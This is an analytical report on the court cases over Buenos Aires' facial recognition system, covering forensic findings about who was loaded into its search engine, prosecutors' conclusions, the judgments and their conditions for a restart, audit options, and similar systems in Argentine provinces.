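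Busaniche thought that Gallardo had done a good job. She told the same reporters that surveillance was a sensitive subject in Buenos Aires because people had repeatedly suspected members of the mayor's party of using the secret services to monitor others. That history makes the queries more worrying, but Gallardo could prove only that the ministry had requested the data, not how it used them. To follow someone with the SRFP, an official would also have had to put the person's RENAPER photograph in the search engine, and a camera would have had to recognise the person.

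### Who was in the search engine

The examiners' findings about the search engine itself are more damaging. In the table of people the software searched for, 8,045 of the 40,689 records, about a fifth, had identity numbers that were not in CONARC. The examiners also found 7,414 such numbers in the file the city used to update its list. Liberatori added the two results in her judgment, and her total of 15,459 is often quoted, including by Amnesty International, as the number of people the city loaded who were not in CONARC. The safer figure is 8,045, because the update file fed the search table and many people were probably in both.

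Some of the 8,045 people may have been wanted when the city loaded their data, so officials may not have singled out all of them. According to administrative court No. 4, the Justice Ministry supplied two versions of CONARC, one from April 2019 and one from the date of its reply. Anyone added after the first and removed before the second would appear in neither, and the 2020 clean-up removed thousands of records in between. Keeping these people in the system was still a breach, because the city had to delete them once their orders lapsed, and it exposed them to the same kind of arrest as the people in the Ombudsman's cases. The examiners found one man still in the search engine in 2022 although no court was looking for him.

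There is firmer evidence that somebody added people by hand. The examiners found 84 records marked "INTERPOL", none of them in CONARC. For 46 of these people, that word was the only reason given. Some of the photographs carried the watermark of Peru's identity registry, so they had not come through the automatic connection to RENAPER. These people may well have been wanted abroad, but the city's rules required a judge's order to load anyone outside CONARC. The records also contradict city officials, who told Gallardo during his visit to the monitoring centre that the process was automatic and left no room for discretion.

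During the same visit, D'Alessandro said the ministry had not loaded a missing child's data into the system, even though the provincial ombudsman and a juvenile judge wanted its help. He said it had also been unable to run a prosecutor's old photographs of unidentified suspects. If that is accurate, officials observed limits in some cases, but the Interpol records show that they did not always do so.

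It is hard to establish who was responsible. D'Alessandro told Wired's reporters that the system recorded everyone who logged in and that their searches could be traced. The examiners, however, found accounts with names such as "Admin" and "Testing" that they could not link to any real person, and 17 accounts with administrator rights. They also inferred from gaps in the automatic numbering that somebody had permanently deleted 356 personal records by hand. Liberatori concluded that the system had searched for 356 people whom nobody could now identify. The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, since the examiners also found leftovers from the software's development and some of the deleted records may have been tests, which is impossible to check now that they are gone.

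### What the prosecutors concluded

In April 2023 the branch of the Ministerio Público Fiscal that investigates public officials concluded that the number of queries had no logical relation to the CONARC wanted list. It calculated that even if the city had reloaded the whole list every month in 2019, more than 190,000 queries a month would be left for other police work. It accepted that the agreement with RENAPER allowed some of these, but found no rational justification for so many.

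The prosecutors also criticised RENAPER, which knew roughly how many fugitives there were and did not react when the queries multiplied. In more than three years, the registry had not recorded any destruction of data, although the agreement required it. RENAPER replied that the agreement was for checking identities and did not provide for storing them. But the examiners had found that the city kept a bank of faces from the registry. The prosecutors asked for a disciplinary investigation at RENAPER.

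The prosecutors also decided to file a criminal complaint over the possible disclosure of official secrets, an offence that carries up to two years in prison. They relied partly on testimony from Brocca, who had suggested that the city might be using the data to find the addresses of drivers who owed traffic fines, and said that a leaked photograph of a suspect in a gang rape had come from a query made under the agreement. Argentine law leaves it to victims to prosecute the separate offence of unlawful access to personal data, so the prosecutors decided to notify the public figures the courts had named. The prosecutors' case concerned how officials had obtained and passed on the data, and did not include an allegation that the city had followed any of those people with its cameras.

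## Whether court-ordered controls can make the system lawful

In 2020, ODIA filed an amparo challenging both Resolution 398/2019 and Law 6339 and asking the court to suspend the system at once. Because the action was collective, the court had to publicise it, and other organisations came forward in 2021. Vía Libre asked to take part as an amicus curiae, and the court agreed. CELS asked to join as a plaintiff. The city's Court of Appeals recorded both requests in its history of the case.

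As a plaintiff, CELS could ask for an expert examination of the system and could appeal, neither of which Vía Libre could do as an amicus. CELS's appeal later changed the outcome.

### From Gallardo's suspension to Liberatori's judgment

In 2021 the city asked Gallardo to refuse the suspension, arguing that the alleged harms were hypothetical and that choosing such a tool was up to elected authorities. Gallardo spent months collecting evidence before he decided. On 7 April 2022 lawyers for ODIA, CELS and the two residents came to the court to read the lists from the Justice Ministry and RENAPER, which he thought too sensitive to release. Four days later he suspended the SRFP. He let the city's ordinary camera monitoring continue and ordered the Airport Security Police to seize the SRFP's data for examination.

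La Nación reported that the order arose from the arrest of a woman who should not have been on the wanted list, and that she had requested the order. According to the court, the plaintiffs requested it. The newspaper also attributed the phrase "illegitimate and arbitrary conduct" to Gallardo, but the later judgments attribute it to ODIA's complaint.

Felipe Miguel, the city's chief of cabinet, accused judges of acting in the political interests of *kirchnerismo*, the movement of then Vice-President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner. In July 2022 a majority of the city's high court granted the city's appeal and removed Gallardo from the case. Marcelo D'Alessandro, the security minister, called facial recognition one of the main tools behind the city's best security figures in 27 years, according to La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial la justicia fallo a favor de la ciudad* (2022). But the city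 had not used the system regularly since March 2020, so it can have contributed little to the recent figures.

The system stayed off after Gallardo's removal. The case passed to Elena Liberatori, who ruled on 7 September 2022. She declared article 1 of Resolution 398/2019 unconstitutional "insofar as" the city had put the SRFP into use without the legal safeguards for residents' personal rights. She annulled everything the ministry had done with the system without a verifiable court order. She also ruled that the system could restart only once two oversight bodies, the legislature's special commission on video surveillance and the city's Ombudsman, were in place and working.

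The judge condemned the way the city had introduced and run the system, but she did not strike down Law 6339 or hold that facial recognition in the street is unconstitutional in itself. She relied mainly on the forensic findings, which showed that the search engine held data on people not known to be wanted by any court.

Liberatori also noted that the city's 2019 agreement with RENAPER cited the 2011 SIBIOS decree as its basis. The channel that the ministry misused was therefore based on a decree that Vía Libre had opposed from the start.

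The first-instance court agreed with CELS about the errors in CONARC. It held that the system had to be judged as a whole, and that the city needed a working arrangement with the national authorities to remove errors.

### What the appeals court decided

The city and its public prosecution service appealed to have the judgment overturned. The plaintiffs also appealed, because the judgment allowed the system to return. They argued that the system was unsafe by design and that no oversight could make it compatible with people's rights.

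On 28 April 2023, Judges Carlos Balbín and Fabiana Schafrik rejected every appeal except that of CELS, which they upheld in part. They agreed with the plaintiffs that private life extends beyond the home to what people do in public spaces. Vía Libre and EFF had relied on the same principle in their 2012 argument about anonymity in the street. But the judges said the state may limit privacy to prosecute crime. They also noted that the city's data-protection law lets it collect personal data without consent for security purposes, and that the plaintiffs had not properly challenged this exception.

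The judges then set out the proportionality test but declined to apply it. They reasoned that a court cannot apply the test in the abstract, and that the city had used the SRFP before the controls required by law were working. They said nobody could know how a properly supervised system would affect people's rights, so it was premature to declare Law 6339 unconstitutional. They noted that legislators had passed the law by 39 votes to 20, and said that any misuse by officials was a matter for the criminal courts and did not invalidate it.

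This reasoning suits wrongful stops and unauthorised searches, which better supervision might prevent, but it is a weaker answer to the objection to scanning everyone. The cameras analyse every passer-by's face however diligent the Ombudsman is, and the judges did not need an audit to know that. They could fairly answer that the plaintiffs had not shown which milder measure would find as many fugitives, and they cited a Supreme Court precedent that requires a court to identify such alternatives. Even so, they postponed the question of proportionality and said that the plaintiffs could sue again if the oversight bodies found that the system violated rights.

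The two residents had asked how many more people would have disappeared if the last dictatorship had owned such a system. The court was much harsher about this argument, calling it "unfortunate, hypothetical, timeless and unfounded", and said that an undemocratic government could abuse any public policy, including education or health. Vía Libre and EFF had raised a very similar point against SIBIOS. The court was probably right that a judge cannot annul a law because of what a future dictator might do with it. But its answer relies on democratic controls to prevent abuse, and the queries about politicians and journalists took place under an elected government while those controls were not working.

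### The conditions for a restart

The appeals court kept Liberatori's requirement of working oversight bodies and added two conditions, both as a result of CELS's appeal.

One was a test for bias, which the judges ordered to establish whether the system affects people differently according to their personal characteristics. CELS had argued that facial recognition makes more mistakes with women and people with darker skin. The judges found this insufficiently supported, but they noted that the witnesses had not revealed how the software worked, so nobody could tell whether it was true of the SRFP.

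The other condition was that the city inform the public. Before switching the system on, the city must explain at each district's public-security forum how the system works and which rules govern it. Residents and local organisations can comment on policing at these forums, which pass the comments to the security ministry. The ministry must respond but can decide whether to change anything.

Neither court ordered an impact assessment, although the lack of one was among ODIA's main complaints. A bias test can show whether the software misidentifies women more often than men, but an impact assessment would also cover whether the arrests are worth the loss of privacy.

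The appeals court's conditions are also loose. It required the city to have the bias tests done but set no limit on how large a difference between groups would be acceptable. The oversight bodies are to run the tests with help from the city "or whoever it considers suitable", which gives the city a say in choosing the experts. Busaniche said in 2024 that the big problem was who would do the audit, and how, and the ruling does not fully settle either question.

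The oversight bodies may be ineffective too. The city told the court that its agreement with the Ombudsman allowed interviews, visits to the monitoring centre and inspection of documents. An auditor limited to these methods would be unlikely to discover that somebody had deleted 356 records by hand. The legislature's first vice-president appoints three of the special commission's five members, so a government with a comfortable majority might be supervised largely by its allies. The commission can call in outside specialists and civil-society organisations, but the law does not require it to.

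### What an audit could find

The appeals court wanted the controls to cover the whole system, including the matching algorithm and CONARC. This would be difficult, since the city had already told the judges that it had no access to the source code. It said it had bought 300 licences for a service and did not own the software.

According to Abel, the supplier said about a year before October 2026 that it could provide no information because it too held only a commercial licence, for a system that belonged to another firm. Neither the city nor the supplier could therefore open the software for a court. Tomás Pomar of ODIA blames governments' general habit of renting proprietary software, which leaves them unable to inspect what they use for public functions.

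At the time of the February 2024 hearing, one side proposed a black-box audit of the system, but the civil-society groups that had brought the case called it insufficient. According to Biometric Update, Pomar said that this kind of test is standard in the market and shows whether a product works, but is unsuitable for critical technology used by the state.

In a black-box audit, the examiners feed faces into the system and record the results without looking at how it produces them. They could film volunteers of different ages, sexes and skin colours, put some of them on a test list, and count the missed and false matches in each group. This could satisfy the court's condition on bias if the examiners know the threshold used in the street and test enough faces.

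Comparing 500 volunteers from one group with a list of 35,000 people gives 17.5 million comparisons. If the software makes one false match per million comparisons, examiners should see about 17 or 18 false matches. A group with twice the error rate would produce about 35, and examiners would probably notice the difference. With a stricter threshold that allows one false match per 100 million comparisons, most such tests would produce none, so examiners could learn little about bias from finding none.

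A data audit examines what goes into the system and what officials do with it. Examiners compare the search list with CONARC, check each request to RENAPER against a court order, and establish who logged in and what they deleted. The Airport Security Police did much of this in 2022 and found the Interpol records that way. A black-box test would have missed those records, because software can recognise a face correctly even when nobody had the right to search for it.

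The most thorough option is to separate the system into its modules and test each one. Suppose a black-box audit found that the SRFP often missed people with darker skin. The cause could be the part that detects a face in the video, the engine that turns the face into a template, or the threshold for an alert. Testing the modules separately would show which part was at fault, and might also show whether the engine keeps the faces of passers-by to improve its performance. These tests require the cooperation of the engine's maker, whose identity has not been disclosed.

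Pomar is right that a black-box audit is not enough. The best reason is that the evidence already in the case is more about data than algorithms. Auditing the data requires no access to the engine, so the supplier's licence does not justify delaying it. Audits should also be repeated, because officials can change the list after each one.

### Would good controls be enough?

The city, its prosecutors and the appeals court all treated the faults as failures in how the system was run. There is a good case for this view. Requiring a judge to approve every name would keep officials from adding people on their own initiative. Individual logins would show who had made each search, and prompt deletion would protect people whose cases had closed. Checking the identity number against the court file might have saved Guillermo Ibarrola from six days in custody.

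Outside verification would also settle disputes that the city's assurances cannot. The city told the appeals court that it had helped remove minor offences from CONARC, reducing the list from 46,000 records to 19,000. Yet the Justice Ministry reported about 40,000 in 2022, and the examiners found a similar number in the SRFP's search table. The reduction may have been temporary, but a court cannot confirm that without an independent check.

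The plaintiffs' objection to scanning everyone would still apply after all of this. Abel mentions San Francisco, where officials held public hearings and concluded that using such a system was not rational. An audit can't settle whether that view or Buenos Aires's is right, but it could supply the facts that the appeals court said it lacked. The court's approach is defensible only if somebody reconsiders proportionality once those facts exist. Under the present orders, that would probably take a new lawsuit.

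### Suspended or allowed back?

Accounts of the system's status in 2026 conflict. Amnesty International's August 2026 report describes the SRFP as suspended. On 8 September, Perfil's *La vigilancia de Javier Milei y Jorge Macri* (2026) reported Amnesty's warning that the national and city governments were expanding their use of drones, cameras, facial recognition and tracking software without enough control or transparency. Four weeks later, Abel reported that the courts had lifted the suspension on the condition that the system can be audited.

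Abel does not name the court or give the date of the ruling. The report may partly describe the conditions set by the 2022 and 2023 judgments, which already allowed the system to restart after certain checks. But Abel also mentions a ban on the supplier training its own AI with the city's footage, and neither judgment ordered one. This suggests a new decision, most likely from 2026.

Abel adds that those involved in the case were still considering which type of audit to carry out, so the condition had not been met and the city could not yet lawfully run the system. Amnesty's description was therefore still accurate in practice in early October. Vía Libre's latest known position is the one Busaniche took in 2024, that the controls must be in place before the system restarts.

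The software may also change. Abel writes that the city wants a more transparent supplier and has reportedly already hired Clearview, a US company known for a search engine that compares faces with billions of photographs from the internet. This reported purchase is for the police. The city's prosecutors have a separate Clearview licence, which is not evidence that the company's software will run on the street cameras.

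If the purchase is confirmed, the bias test would have to examine the new software, because results for the old engine would be of little use. The choice of product would matter even more. Matching faces against a list approved by judges would fit the city's rules, but Clearview's internet search could identify almost anyone, including people at a demonstration, and would be very hard to reconcile with the ban on loading data on people who are not in CONARC.

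### Similar systems in other provinces

*Reconocimiento facial avanzan en varias provincias sistemas como el que la Justicia* (Brodersen, 2025) reports that while the courts kept the SRFP off, comparable systems advanced in the provinces of Santa Fe, Salta and Mendoza and in Quilmes, a municipality south of the capital. Brodersen cites a November 2025 study warning that companies recording faces were expanding across Latin America with little regulation or official information.

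The Buenos Aires rulings do not stop this, because they bind only the city government and rest largely on the city's own laws. Residents of the provinces would have to bring their own cases. Any province that takes its search list from CONARC would also include that list's errors in its system. Mendoza's governor, Alfredo Cornejo, signed a decree regulating facial recognition cameras in August 2026 and expects them to help "corner criminals", according to Villegas in *Cornejo confía en que podrá “acorralar a los delincuentes” con las cámaras*.
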